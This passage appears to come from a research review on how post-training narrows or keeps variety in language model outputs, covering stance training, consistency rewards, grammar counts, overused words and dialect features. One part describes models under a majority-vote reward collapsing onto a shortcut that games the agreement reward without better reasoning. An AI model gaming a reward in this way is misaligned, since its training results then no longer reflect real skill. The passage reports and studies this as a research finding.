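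They then took the Llama-3.1 copies that SFT had made one-sided and tried to repair them by training only on recognition questions. After a few updates, recognition and the ability to take either side when asked (the request score) had both risen from near zero to more than 90%. By the end, recognition was 94% and the request score was 95%, while the copies still chose the trained side by default 90% of the time on average. This default rate stayed at 92% or higher in ten copies but fell to 35% in one.

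Dierking and colleagues don't conclude that losing recognition causes the other loss. The recognition and request prompts have similar wording, so practice with one may help directly with the other.

A copy that could no longer tell the answers apart would pass about 25% of the recognition questions by guessing. The copies passed 11%, so they must often have picked the trained answer even when the opposite answer was correct. This looks more like a strong habit of picking the trained answer regardless of the question than like missing knowledge. A habit would also explain why so little training undid the damage.

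The written answers support the same conclusion. After 1,314 updates, the Llama-3.1 copies could take either side on 0.7% of the two-option questions. But when the same copies had to argue in their own words for the side they were trained against, they averaged 4.89 on the seven-point scale, down from 6.28 but still on the requested side. The two-option test alone would have suggested an almost total loss of ability.

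A second experiment, with opinion questions from the Pew Research Center, weakens the link between recognition and taking sides. The two sides were the majority positions of very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans. Before training, the model could take either side on 46% of the test questions but passed the recognition test on only 13%, so on at least a third of the questions it could take either side without passing the recognition test. One-sided training lowered the share of questions on which it could take either side to 31% but raised recognition to 33%. If failures of recognition caused the failures to take sides, the two scores should have moved in the same direction.

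All of these experiments concern values, not grammar. A value question shows the model both options and the instruction describes the one to choose, whereas nobody points out the choice between "I think that she left" and "I think she left". Raters also seldom compare two answers on that point, so ordinary preference tuning probably affects grammar more weakly and less directly. The same design would still work well for grammar. A researcher could train a model to keep "that" and track how often it does so by default, whether it uses the shorter form on request, and whether it recognises where English allows the omission. The DPO results make it plausible that the model could keep "that" almost every time by default and still be able to omit it. The results from the written answers show why this should be tested in a format that the training didn't use.

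### Choosing the mix in advance

Dierking and colleagues also propose a way to keep several viewpoints in a model's default answers. MARA, the method that pays a bonus for less likely good answers, aims to make all good answers equally common. With stance-distribution matching, the developer decides how common each viewpoint should be. If p(s) is the share of the model's answers that express viewpoint s, and q(s) is the share the developer wants, the objective becomes

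$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,R(y) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}) - \kappa\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q).$$

The new weight, κ, controls how much the model loses by straying from the target. The effect is easiest to follow with two viewpoints, A and B, where every answer expressing A earns Δ more reward than every answer expressing B. At the optimum,

$$\frac{p(A)}{p(B)} = \left(\frac{p_{\text{base}}(A)}{p_{\text{base}}(B)}\right)^{\frac{\beta}{\beta+\kappa}} \left(\frac{q(A)}{q(B)}\right)^{\frac{\kappa}{\beta+\kappa}} \exp\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\beta+\kappa}\right).$$

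When κ is 0, this is the ordinary optimum, and the last factor grows without limit as β approaches 0. When κ is positive, the denominator under Δ never falls below κ. Suppose the starting model and the target are both split 50/50, Δ is 0.1 and β is 0.001. Ordinary RLHF would multiply the odds by e^100, but with κ at 1 the optimal split is about 52.5/47.5.

The penalty protects only the feature that the developer names. Answers that express the same viewpoint have the same probabilities relative to each other as under ordinary RLHF, so a model could present both sides of an argument in the intended proportions and still use the same few phrases for each.

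One judge model identifies the prompts that concern the chosen dimension, and another rates each answer on a seven-point scale. Dierking and colleagues tried this in two preliminary runs, each with a reward on one dimension and a target on another. In the first run, the reward raised the default toward competition and status from 43% to 97%. On the authority dimension, which had the target, the KL divergence between the model's answers and the target fell from 0.58 to 0.24. In the second run, it fell from 1.12 to 0.67, a proportionally smaller improvement. They attribute this to the many questions in that run that touched on both dimensions, so that the reward partly worked against the target. They haven't yet shown that the method preserves the model's ability to take either side on request.

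To reduce the number of samples needed, both runs compared the target with answers pooled across prompts. A model can meet such a target by always giving one answer to one question and the opposite answer to another, so a user who repeats a question may see no variety. A target for grammar would have the same weakness, because a model could use "that" in 40% of possible places by always using it after some verbs and never after others.

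### Paying a model to agree with itself

In the experiments on values, the researchers chose which side to push the model towards. A consistency reward instead pushes the model towards its own most common answer by rewarding answers that agree with it. Developers have reason to try this because correct answers are expensive to collect, whereas a model's own answers are free. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested several such rewards on maths problems in *Don't Peek at the Answer*.

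Suppose a model is trained on a problem with no answer supplied. It writes eight solutions, and a program extracts the final number from each. Five solutions end in 12, two in 15 and one in 9. The five that match the majority each earn a reward of 1, even if the right answer is 15, and the other three earn 0. GRPO, the algorithm that Ye and colleagues build on, then subtracts the group's average reward of 0.625 and divides by the standard deviation of 0.48. This gives each majority solution a score of +0.77 and each of the others −1.29. Training raises the probability of the tokens in the majority solutions and lowers it for those in the others, so next time perhaps seven of the eight solutions will end in 12. Once all eight do, their rewards are equal and every score is zero, so the vote has no further effect on that problem.

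The method uses a majority vote, so it works when the model gives the correct answer more often than any particular wrong one. When the most common answer is wrong, training makes the model more likely to repeat it.

Ye and colleagues trained three small models on 7,500 maths problems and tested them on nine benchmarks, mostly maths and code. They compared majority voting with three other rewards that don't require correct answers. Self-certainty and entropy minimisation reward the model for being more confident in its predictions, using different measures of confidence. CoReward combines votes across reworded versions of the same problem, which trains the model to give the same answer to each version. The table shows average scores in per cent.

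| Training signal | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 24.0 | 28.0 | 29.5 |
| Correct answers | 35.6 | 31.5 | 43.9 |
| Majority vote | 32.6 | 30.9 | 41.4 |
| Self-certainty | 29.8 | 28.4 | 41.0 |
| Entropy minimisation | 33.5 | 27.7 | 41.2 |
| CoReward | 34.7 | 30.5 | 41.3 |

Majority voting produced at least three quarters of the improvement that correct answers did, but it did less well on hard problems, where a model's most common answer is more likely to be wrong. On GSM8K's grade-school problems, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 71% to 90.5% with voting and to 90.8% with correct answers. On the 2025 AIME, a difficult competition for school students, it rose from 1.7% to 4.2% with voting and to 11.3% with correct answers.

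The averages also overstate how well the consistency rewards work. Accuracy often rose early in training and then dropped sharply. For the methods that collapsed late, Ye and colleagues report the best version saved during training, which they picked using a separate set of problems. A developer with no correct answers would have trouble knowing when to stop training.

The drop came with a rapid fall in the number of different final answers. Eventually the model gave the same answer to whole batches of different problems. It had stopped responding to the problem at all, which goes beyond settling on one answer per problem. Ye and colleagues attribute this to a shortcut in which the model makes a few answer tokens more likely on every problem. The shortcut earns the agreement reward just as well as better reasoning does, and it is much easier to learn.

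Their remedy blocks the shortcut by adjusting only the probabilities of the reasoning tokens, not those of the answer tokens that follow. The reward for a solution is the share of the group that reached the same answer, so in the example the solutions ending in 12, 15 and 9 would receive 5/8, 2/8 and 1/8. The model also compares pairs of its own solutions and gives a short answer each time, which adds votes with little extra computation. With these changes, the three models averaged 35.2%, 31.2% and 43.3%, close to the results of training with correct answers, and training remained stable. When Ye and colleagues trained on the test problems themselves, without their answers, the method beat majority voting by 4.24 points. The method still rewards agreement, so a common wrong answer receives a higher reward than a rare correct one.

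Ye and colleagues counted different final answers, not wordings or grammatical forms, so they did not measure how consistency rewards affect linguistic variety. In theory, the effect depends on what the reward compares. If it compares only final answers, a solution that begins "Suppose that x is even" and one that begins "Suppose x is even" earn the same reward when both end in 12. At the KL-penalised optimum, the model would keep using both openings in their original proportions, although in real training it can drift towards one of them. A reward that compared whole texts would directly favour whichever opening was already more common.

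Opinions are a worse fit for such rewards than maths, because people are not perfectly consistent about them. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) compares nine models with human survey respondents. On one set of questions about values, people gave the same answer to reworded versions about 85% of the time. One model, Scout, did so about 90% of the time, and the other eight always did. The human rate is the target, because the benchmark tests whether models can stand in for respondents. Training for more consistency would move Scout further from that rate, and it couldn't bring the other eight closer because they are already fully consistent on these questions.

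### Right every time, in any words

When users complain that a model is inconsistent, they usually mean that it gets something right one day and wrong the next. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured this with 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be right on repeated tries and across the variants, they averaged 85.8%.

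Part of that fall is arithmetic, since a model that is right 97% of the time on independent tries gets four in a row right only 89% of the time. Kelly and colleagues also built the groups from questions that at least one of five models had already failed, so the rates don't apply to easy questions in general.

Their measure counts only whether answers are correct. A model that replied "Four", "There are four" and "I can see four mugs without steam" would get full marks, while one that replied "Five" in the same words every time would get none. A model can therefore be reliable in this sense however much its wording varies. Majority voting also works well in this case, because the correct answers of a model that is right 97% of the time will almost always outnumber its mistakes. A consistency reward on the final answer could then make the model more reliable without requiring the same wording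 each time.

### Training on how much people vary

Some experiments push in the opposite direction and use fine-tuning to bring a model's variety to the human level. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measure variety by collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match. If answer i has probability p_i, the collision probability is the sum of the squares:

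$$C(p) = \sum_i p_i^2.$$

If people split 60/40 and the model splits 90/10, their collision probabilities are 0.52 and 0.82. The collision ratio is the model's probability divided by the human one, in this case 1.58. A ratio above 1 means that the model repeats itself more than people agree with one another, and a ratio below 1 means that it varies too much.

Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four small instruction-tuned models, two Gemma and two Qwen, on people's answers to three large opinion surveys. Each prompt described a demographic group and asked the model to pick an answer. Before fine-tuning, three models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and the fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, started close to 1. After training on more than about 3,000 examples, every model's median came within 10% of the human level on every survey.

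Smaller datasets could make matters worse. Early in fine-tuning, the ratio for Qwen3.5-2B jumped to 2.22 on the US General Social Survey before coming back down. Skobelev and colleagues explain how this can happen by splitting the expected gap into parts. If p is the human distribution, q the fitted model's, and b the average error of q over many repetitions of the training, then

$$\mathbb{E}[C(q)] - C(p) = \operatorname{Var}(q) + \lVert b\rVert^2 + 2\,p\cdot b.$$

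The variance is never negative, so noise in the data tends to reduce variety. Suppose people split 50/50 on a question, and small samples lead one trained model to a 70/30 split and another to 30/70. Their average is still 50/50, but each has a collision probability of 0.58 instead of 0.50. The squared error is never negative either, so only the last term can make a model too varied, for instance when the model starts out giving some probability to many answers that people never choose. In tests with thousands of tiny networks trained on two artificial languages, some networks were too varied, but too little variety was more common.

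They also prove that the difference between the two collision probabilities can't exceed the square root of KL(p‖q), so a divergence of 0.01 limits the difference to 0.1. SFT lowers this divergence as it fits the data better, so enough examples must eventually make the model's output about as varied as its source.

The theorem guarantees that the model moves toward the variety of whatever source its examples come from, whether that is thousands of survey respondents or, as in Olmo 3's Think line, two teacher models. It is therefore compatible with the large loss of variety that Karouzos and colleagues found after SFT. Matching the source's collision probability also doesn't guarantee the right answers, because a model that reverses a 60/40 split among respondents has the same collision probability as they do.

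Skobelev and colleagues also had the same four models write programs, and compared the structure of those programs with that of solutions people had submitted to the same problems. Before fine-tuning, the Gemma models' programs were more alike than the human ones, and the Qwen models' were more varied. The models' ratios to the human level ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, and fine-tuning on the human solutions moved all four closer to 1. The human programs were all correct, but the models' programs only had to be valid Python, so some of Qwen's extra variety may have come from programs that didn't work.

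Groot, Lacunes and Ilia (2025) come closer to everyday language in *Learning to vary*. They used the Provo Corpus, in which about 40 people guessed the next word at each of 2,687 points in 55 short passages. Ordinary training text supplies one continuation at each point, but they trained on all of the guesses, so a word that ten people chose appeared ten times as often as a word that one person chose. They measured the distance between the model's word probabilities and people's as half the sum of the absolute differences. On this scale, which runs from 0 to 1, a 90/10 split is 0.3 away from a 60/40 split.

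| Training data | GPT-2 | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.607 | 0.812 |
| The passage's actual next word | 0.612 | 0.805 |
| People's most common guess | 0.556 | 0.563 |
| All of the guesses | 0.550 | 0.499 |
| One half of the people against the other | 0.443 | 0.443 |

The last row is a realistic limit, because two groups of people also differ from each other. Training on all the guesses brought Mistral most of the way to that limit. Training on only the most common guess achieved about four fifths of the same gain, which suggests that the model mainly learned which words people tend to expect. Including the rarer guesses still halved the remaining distance to the limit. For GPT-2, an untuned model from 2019, they made hardly any difference. The setup may have exaggerated the value of the rarer guesses for Mistral. The full data included a separate example for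 every person's guess, so it probably gave the model many more training updates than the most common guesses alone.

Groot and colleagues also tested both models on factual questions with a single correct answer, sampling 40 replies to each. GPT-2's low score improved a little, but Mistral's got worse. Training Mistral to spread probability over several plausible words seems to have made it less reliable when only one word is correct.

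## Grammar and vocabulary in generated text

Few training experiments have measured grammar. Most of the evidence comes from researchers parsing text that models have already written and counting its features. These counts reveal patterns that a reader would miss in a single answer, but showing that post-training caused them is harder.

### News stories by two generations of models

In *More Aligned, Less Diverse?*, Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues (2026) compared opening paragraphs from the *New York Times* with paragraphs that models wrote when given the headline and the first three words of the real paragraph. Six were base models from 2023: Falcon 7B, Mistral 7B and four sizes of LLaMA. The other six were newer, instruction-tuned models: Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o, a later Mistral 7B and three sizes of Qwen 2.5. The *Times* paragraphs came from the winter of 2023–24 and the spring of 2025.

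Gude and colleagues parsed the text with the English Resource Grammar, a detailed grammar that linguists wrote by hand. It assigns a construction to every phrase and a lexical type to every word. A lexical type specifies what a word can combine with. In "Critics said the plan was unfair", "said" has a type for verbs that take a clause, while "undermines" in "This undermines the plan" has a type for verbs that take a noun phrase. They then calculated the Shannon entropy of the constructions and lexical types, along with the Simpson index, which is one minus the collision probability and gives rare types less weight than entropy does.

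The *Times* had the most varied constructions and the newer models had the least varied. The older base models scored highest for lexical types, followed by the *Times* and then the newer models. The *Times* hardly changed between the two periods. Gude and colleagues present these scores only as charts but give exact figures for the sentences.

| Source | Sentences the grammar could parse | Average length in tokens | 15 tokens or fewer | Fragments |
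|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Times*, 2023–24 | 93.4% | 22.3 | 33% | 13% |
| Older base models | 96.4–97.7% | 18.2–19.4 | 35–39% | 10–13% |
| *Times*, 2025 | 94.8% | 22.2 | 32% | 12% |
| Newer tuned models | 97.9–98.5% | 25.6–29.9 | 1–4% | 2% |

A third of the sentences in the *Times* are short, but the newer models almost never wrote a short one. Some of them also wrote simpler sentences for their length, judging by how long the grammar took to parse them. Sentences of 41 to 45 tokens took an average of 52 seconds to parse if they came from the 2025 *Times* and 36 seconds if they came from GPT-4o. Those from the later Mistral and the smaller Qwen models took about as long as those from the *Times*.

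The two groups of models differ in much more than tuning. Most of the newer models were trained on at least 13 trillion tokens, compared with 1 to 1.5 trillion for the older ones whose developers disclosed a figure, and the newer group also includes larger models. The base models were given text to continue, while the tuned models were told to act as a professional journalist and write one paragraph of several sentences. That instruction alone could have removed most of the fragments. The closest to a matched pair is Mistral 7B, whose share of short sentences fell from 38% to 4%, but its version and prompt changed along with the tuning.

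Part of the fall in grammatical variety may be a side effect of removing factual errors. The models were prompted with a headline and three words, which didn't include details such as who was arrested or on what day. The older models supplied names, dates and quotations anyway, and presumably made many of them up, while the newer ones kept to general statements. Gude and colleagues suggest that the newer models are more careful about stating false facts, and that this affects their syntax, because a paragraph without names, measurements or "said" lacks the constructions that go with them. Researchers could test this by giving every model the facts of the story along with the headline.

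### The same models before and after tuning

Guo and colleagues avoided most of these problems by comparing the base and tuned versions of six models on story prompts. To measure syntactic diversity, they used a parser to turn each sentence into a tree that links every word to the word it depends on and labels each word's part of speech. An algorithm then compared pairs of trees by the local patterns they share, such as a noun with an article and an adjective attached, and the average distance between trees gave the diversity score.

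Tuned models used a larger share of distinct n-grams than their base versions, but their sentence structures and meanings were less varied, with the larger drop in structure. In OLMo, SFT barely changed any of the three measures, and DPO then made wording more varied but sentence structure less so.

The tuned models' sentences also covered only part of the range of human syntax. More than 99% of the models' sentences had structures within the range that people use in stories. But only 35% of human structures fell within Llama's range, 38% within Gemma's and 39% within OLMo's, compared with 66% for Mistral and 75% for Falcon and Qwen. It is unclear how much of this gap comes from tuning, because there are no matching figures for the base models. Adding "be as creative as possible" to the prompt barely changed any of the three diversity scores.

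Guo and colleagues found that lexical diversity rose after tuning, while Gude and colleagues found that it fell more than anything else they measured. These results mostly don't conflict, because the two studies counted different things. Guo and colleagues counted words and short sequences of words, while Gude and colleagues counted lexical types, which describe grammar more than vocabulary. For example, "undermines", "weakens" and "erodes" are different words, but all can have the same lexical type, a verb that takes a noun phrase. A model that used all three instead of repeating one would score higher on the first measure and the same on the second. Both studies are therefore compatible with tuned models using more words in fewer grammatical patterns.

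Model size still complicates the comparison of generations. Guo and colleagues found that, in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, variety of wording rose steadily with size, while variety of structure peaked at 7 billion. Larger models could therefore account for some of the fall in constructions that Gude and colleagues observed.

### Explanations that resemble one another

In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026) had the base and tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B answer multiple-choice questions from three benchmarks and write five explanations for each answer. They measured the share of two-word sequences that were distinct and how much each explanation overlapped with the other four.

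The five explanations became more alike after tuning in all nine combinations of model and benchmark. The share of distinct two-word sequences fell in six and rose in three. The two measures can diverge because repeating a phrase within one explanation lowers a base model's share of distinct sequences without making that explanation more like the others.

Tuning may change a model's answer or the length of its explanation, and either could affect these scores. Proskurina and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, using only questions where both versions chose the same answer and cutting each pair of explanations to the same length. The table shows the change from the base to the tuned model in scores that range from 0 to 1.

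| Model | Distinct word pairs, all questions | Distinct word pairs, matched | Variety across explanations, all questions | Variety across explanations, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.034 | −0.001 | −0.080 | −0.036 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.031 | +0.050 | −0.088 | −0.069 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.022 | +0.053 | −0.041 | −0.012 |

As Proskurina and colleagues conclude, the changes persist after matching, but for Qwen and Llama the loss of variety across explanations shrinks by more than half. Much of the apparent narrowing in these two models may therefore come from changes in answers and length, although the results before and after matching aren't perfectly comparable because the matched questions are a subset.

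These results also differ from Guo and colleagues' finding on wording, although both studies counted distinct word sequences. The task is a likely reason, because base models have less opportunity to repeat themselves in a short explanation of a science question than in a story.

### A study that found no effect of tuning

By contrast, Mahapatra (2026) concludes in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* that tuning makes no difference to style. Mahapatra counts occurrences of 24 markers, including semicolons, bullet points, headers and phrases such as "delve into". A marker's amplification ratio is its frequency in a model's output divided by its frequency in a large sample of training text, so a ratio of 1 means it is equally frequent in both. Each model wrote 1,000 essays on 15 topics, such as remote work and climate change.

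| Model pair | Average ratio, base | Average ratio, tuned | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 8.1 | 104.6 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.0 | 10.9 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4 | 10.6 | 0.89 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.9 | 7.0 | 0.46 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, and Mahapatra concludes that alignment training isn't the cause of the "AI voice". But the average rose in three of the four pairs, and even a thirteenfold rise wasn't significant. The test therefore has very little power, so the lack of a significant effect is weak evidence that there is none. The Mistral pair is also mismatched, because the base model is version 0.3 and the tuned model is version 0.2. Mahapatra ends the abstract by saying that preference optimisation reshapes the distribution of language, which contradicts the main text.

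The large OLMo figure is also misleading. More than four fifths of it comes from headers, which the tuned model used 2,097 times as often as they appear in its baseline text, OLMo's training corpus Dolma. Mahapatra found almost no headers in Dolma (a frequency of 0.000042%), compared with 0.034% in the Pile, the baseline for the Llama and Mistral models. Against the Pile, the same output would have a ratio of about 2.6.

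Even a better version of this test wouldn't settle whether tuning reduces variety. A model could use all 24 markers at the same rates as its training text and still write the same essay every time. The measure also mixes style with genre. Web text includes recipes, forum posts and computer code, and hardly any of it contains "in conclusion", whereas an essay often does. Mahapatra similarly argues that a model may have learned correctly how people write essays and look strange only because users keep asking it for essays, an effect the paper calls context shift. Human essays on the same 15 topics would be a much better baseline.

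Mahapatra also trained small models from scratch with a bonus for spreading probability more evenly. At the strongest setting, the share of distinct four-word sequences rose from 0.28 to 0.80. But perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text, rose from 48 to 787. The model had probably become much worse at English, since nonsense also scores well on distinct sequences, but Mahapatra interprets the change as diversity and not as a loss of quality.

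Individual markers can become more or less common after tuning. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) describes a small test in which Llama 3.1 8B wrote ten essays before and after tuning. Formatting features such as headers and lists fell from 28 to 5. Em dashes fell from four to none, but four is too few to support a conclusion. The drop in formatting is clearer and suggests that a marker's frequency depends on what each developer rewarded. If so, averaging markers across developers could hide real but opposite effects.

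### Participles, "delve" and the raters

Studies using different methods have found some of the same grammatical habits. Alex Reinhart and colleagues (2025) gave models 500 words of human text, asked for the next 500, and counted how often 66 grammatical and rhetorical features appeared. According to the summary in *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025), tuned models used present participial clauses, such as "killing all on board" at the end of a sentence about a crash, two to five times as often as people did. Tuned models also used 1.5 to 2 times as many nominalisations, which are nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "reduction". Llama's base versions came closer to human writing than its tuned versions did. Gude and colleagues, using a different grammar and different texts, also found that participial phrases were typical of the newer models.

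Readers notice an overused word sooner than an overused type of clause. By 2024, "delve" was appearing so often in scientific abstracts that people took it as a sign of ChatGPT. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), Tom Juzek and Zina Ward listed possible causes, including the training algorithm, the sampling settings and human feedback, and warned that it would be hard to tell how much each contributed.

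For a later study, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) cut 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020 in half and had the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B continue them. The tuned version used "nuanced" 51 times per million words, and the base version 0.6 times. For the verb "underscore", the rates were 125 and 4. The exact ratio for "nuanced" is unreliable because the base model used the word only once or twice in 2.3 million words, but the tuned model clearly used it more. The tuned model used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and 813 of those were also significantly more frequent in its output than in the real abstracts. This is good evidence that post-training caused the overuse in this model, but it doesn't show which stage was responsible, because the tuned version had been through both SFT and DPO.

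To find out whether raters like these words, Juzek and Ward made 30 pairs of abstracts of similar length and content. One abstract in each pair contained many more of the words the tuned model favoured. They left out abstracts with "delve" and other notorious words, which people might already dislike. Companies often hire raters in the Global South, so Juzek and Ward recruited 400 participants there, most of them in Africa. In the 4,039 ratings that passed their quality checks, participants chose the abstract with more of the favoured words 52.4% of the time.

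A preference as small as 52.4% could still matter, since the KL-penalised optimum would turn it into a 72/28 split at a β of 0.1. But it is unclear whether the preference exists. Juzek and Ward's main test treats all the ratings as independent, although the same people and abstracts recur throughout. Their second analysis accounts for this, but it tests whether the figure differs from zero, not from 50% as it should. The published numbers imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, which puts the result only 1.5 standard errors above an even split, so it could easily be due to chance.

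"Nuanced" does not fit the theory easily. Its frequency rose more than that of any other word, but participants chose the abstract with more favoured words only 46.6% of the time when that abstract contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% for the other pairs. Earlier raters may have liked the word, and people may have come to associate it with chatbots by 2025. Alternatively, the word may have come from the SFT examples and not from raters' preferences.

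### Elias and the lighthouse

Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, used five versions of the prompt "Write a story" to sample 20,000 stories from Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo reasoning model. They found that 88.3% of the stories contained at least one of 11 words, including "Elias", "Mara", "clockmaker" and "lighthouse", and that more than half had a lighthouse.

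They then searched the data behind OLMo 3, which its developers publish. The table gives occurrences per million words.

| Word | Generated stories | Published novels | Fiction in OLMo's pretraining data | Fiction in OLMo's post-training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| Mara | 5,200 | 3.9 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
| lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |

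The names are much more common in the post-training stories than in novels or on the web, so OLMo most likely picked them up in post-training. Of 78,958 post-training stories, 3,053 contain at least one of the 11 words. The share of stories that do rises from 3.0% in the SFT data to 8.0% in the DPO data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data.

No other study has come this close to connecting a specific habit with specific documents. But Hamilton and Mimno add that frequency alone can't explain the result. A model that copied the mix of its post-training stories would use one of these words in about 4% of its own stories, but the actual figure is 88%. The gap is especially wide for "lighthouse", which is only about twice as common in the post-training stories as in novels, but about 300 times as common in the generated ones.

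Part of the gap may come from the prompts. Many of the post-training stories are fan fiction or have adult content, and were probably written in response to requests for it. A bare "Write a story" calls for something generic, and Hamilton and Mimno found the lighthouse stories concentrated among the generic fiction. The relevant figure is therefore the proportion of lighthouse stories among responses to similar prompts, which could be well above 4%. Hamilton and Mimno also suggest another explanation, which they haven't tested, that alignment steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult material and so towards the safest stories left.

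Hamilton and Mimno's DPO figure counts only the preferred story in each pair, so the rejected stories need checking too. DPO directly favours "Elias" only if the name appears more often in the preferred stories than in the rejected ones, in which case even a small dataset could have a large effect. The decisive experiment would be to remove the 3,053 stories, repeat the post-training and ask the model for stories again.

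Removing a model's favourite name might only give it a new favourite. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, collected 44,782 stories from 20 models in four languages. With ordinary prompts, two characters drawn at random from one model's stories had the same name 7.3% of the time on average. When the prompt banned a list of overused names, the models concentrated on other names, and the share of names found among real people fell by more than half. This suggests that much of the problem lies in how the models choose names, regardless of which names their data favour. Mozo Quesada and colleagues say that Hamilton and Mimno trace the pattern entirely to its source documents, but Hamilton and Mimno make a weaker claim.

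### Do tuned models copy the other speaker's grammar?

People in conversation tend to reuse each other's sentence structures. After hearing "I gave you the book", a speaker is more likely to say "you sent your mother the letter" than "you sent the letter to your mother". If a tuned model did this more than its base version, its grammar would follow the user's more closely, which would work against a single fixed style.

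In *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap*, Eberstadt (2026) tested eight pairs of base and tuned Llama and Gemma models on 707 everyday conversations. A model replaced one of the two speakers, and a parser broke each turn into grammar rules, such as "a noun phrase can consist of an article and a noun". Eberstadt checked whether each rule in the human's turn appeared again in the model's reply. Base models reused 14% to 17% of the rules, and tuned models reused 19% to 26%. Reuse rose in all eight pairs, and overall the odds of reuse were 1.56 times as high after tuning.

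Eberstadt also compared each reply with a human turn from a different conversation, which the model had never seen. The tuned models' replies overlapped more with these unrelated turns too, which copying can't explain. Their replies used more grammatical rules, so they matched more of the rules in any human turn by chance. The greater overlap with users' own turns therefore doesn't show that tuning makes models imitate their users.

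When Eberstadt held the number of different rules in the reply constant, the result reversed, and the odds of reuse were 0.60 times as high for tuned models as for base models. Among replies of sizes that both versions commonly produced, the figure was 0.66. Before the adjustment, base models appeared to reuse the other speaker's grammar about as much as people did, and every tuned model reused it more than people did. After the adjustment, every base model had about twice the odds of reuse that people had, or higher, while the tuned models were level with people or only somewhat above them.

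Both results are correct, but they answer different questions. A user who talks to a tuned model will see more of their own sentence structures in its replies, because the replies contain more structure of every kind. Someone who wants to know whether tuning strengthened the tendency to copy needs the adjusted figure. Even that figure doesn't cleanly isolate the causal effect, because tuning also changes the amount of structure in a reply. Unlike the human speakers, the models were also limited to 40 tokens per reply.

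The adjusted result agrees with earlier work on the same conversations. In *Do language models accommodate their users?*, Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2026), who built the dataset, added film dialogue and radio interviews and measured features such as length, function words and the share of new words in each reply. Tuned models generally adapted to the other speaker less than base models did, and were often closer to human behaviour as a result. Proper nouns were the exception, as tuned models repeated names of people and places that the other speaker had used more than humans do.

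Eberstadt's reversal is a reason to check other grammatical comparisons for the same problem. In Gude and colleagues' news study, the newer models wrote sentences about 40% longer than the older models did, and longer sentences have more room for a participial clause or a second noun phrase.

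## Dialects, variable grammar and artificial languages

A base model's training data contains enough standard written English for the model to learn participial clauses and words like "nuanced", but far less dialect grammar. If a tuned model never writes "the car needs washed", the base model may have had too few examples to learn the form.

Linguists often study variable grammar through sociolinguistic interviews, in which people talk at length about their own lives and pay less attention to how they speak. Duncan (2024), in *Does ChatGPT have sociolinguistic competence?*, had ChatGPT write a collection of such interviews and examined seven grammatical features that vary among English speakers. ChatGPT hardly varied on features where one variant breaks a grammar-book rule. But it kept and dropped "that" at rates close to people's, and its choices depended on the rest of the sentence. It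 did not reproduce the way the rate depends on who is speaking.

The result for "that" shows that a tuned model can keep optional variation. ChatGPT's rate of leaving out "that" was much closer to people's than the rate for the tuned model in the invented family A, which left it out only 8% of the time by default. This is perhaps because an interview calls for conversational English and most requests to an assistant don't.

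Duncan attributes the missing variation to both the training data and human feedback. Either could be responsible, since dialect speech is rare on the web and raters may mark it down. Separating their effects would require ChatGPT's base model, which OpenAI hasn't released. With that model, a researcher could prompt it with the opening of a real interview with a dialect speaker and count how often it used that speaker's variants in its continuation.

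### Underuse and misuse

Even without a base model, where a form appears can help explain why it is scarce. A model that underuses a form puts it where speakers do, but less often, while a model that misuses it puts it where speakers wouldn't or gives it the wrong meaning. In African American English, for example, "He be working Sundays" means he usually works on Sundays. A model that wrote "He be working right now" would be misusing this habitual "be".

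A reward that discourages a form can make a model underuse it. If the reward is lower by the same amount wherever the form appears, the KL-penalised optimum divides the odds of using it by the same factor in every context. For example, if speakers use a form 80% of the time in one context, 20% in another and never in a third, dividing the odds by 16 lowers the rates to 20%, 1.5% and zero. The form becomes rarer, but it is still most common where speakers use it most, and it hasn't spread to the context where they would reject it.

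Misuse therefore suggests that the tuned model lacks information about how the form is used. It doesn't show whether the problem began in pretraining, because post-training on bad examples could also cause a model to misplace a form.

Suppression could explain why stigmatised variants are nearly absent from Duncan's interviews. It is harder to explain the missing social pattern for "that" this way. If younger speakers drop "that" more often than older ones, lowering the odds of dropping it equally for both groups would still leave a difference between them. ChatGPT may never have learned the difference, since web text rarely comes with the writer's age or class. Or it may have written every interviewee in much the same voice, as would be expected from Kang and colleagues' account of post-training.

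### African American English on request

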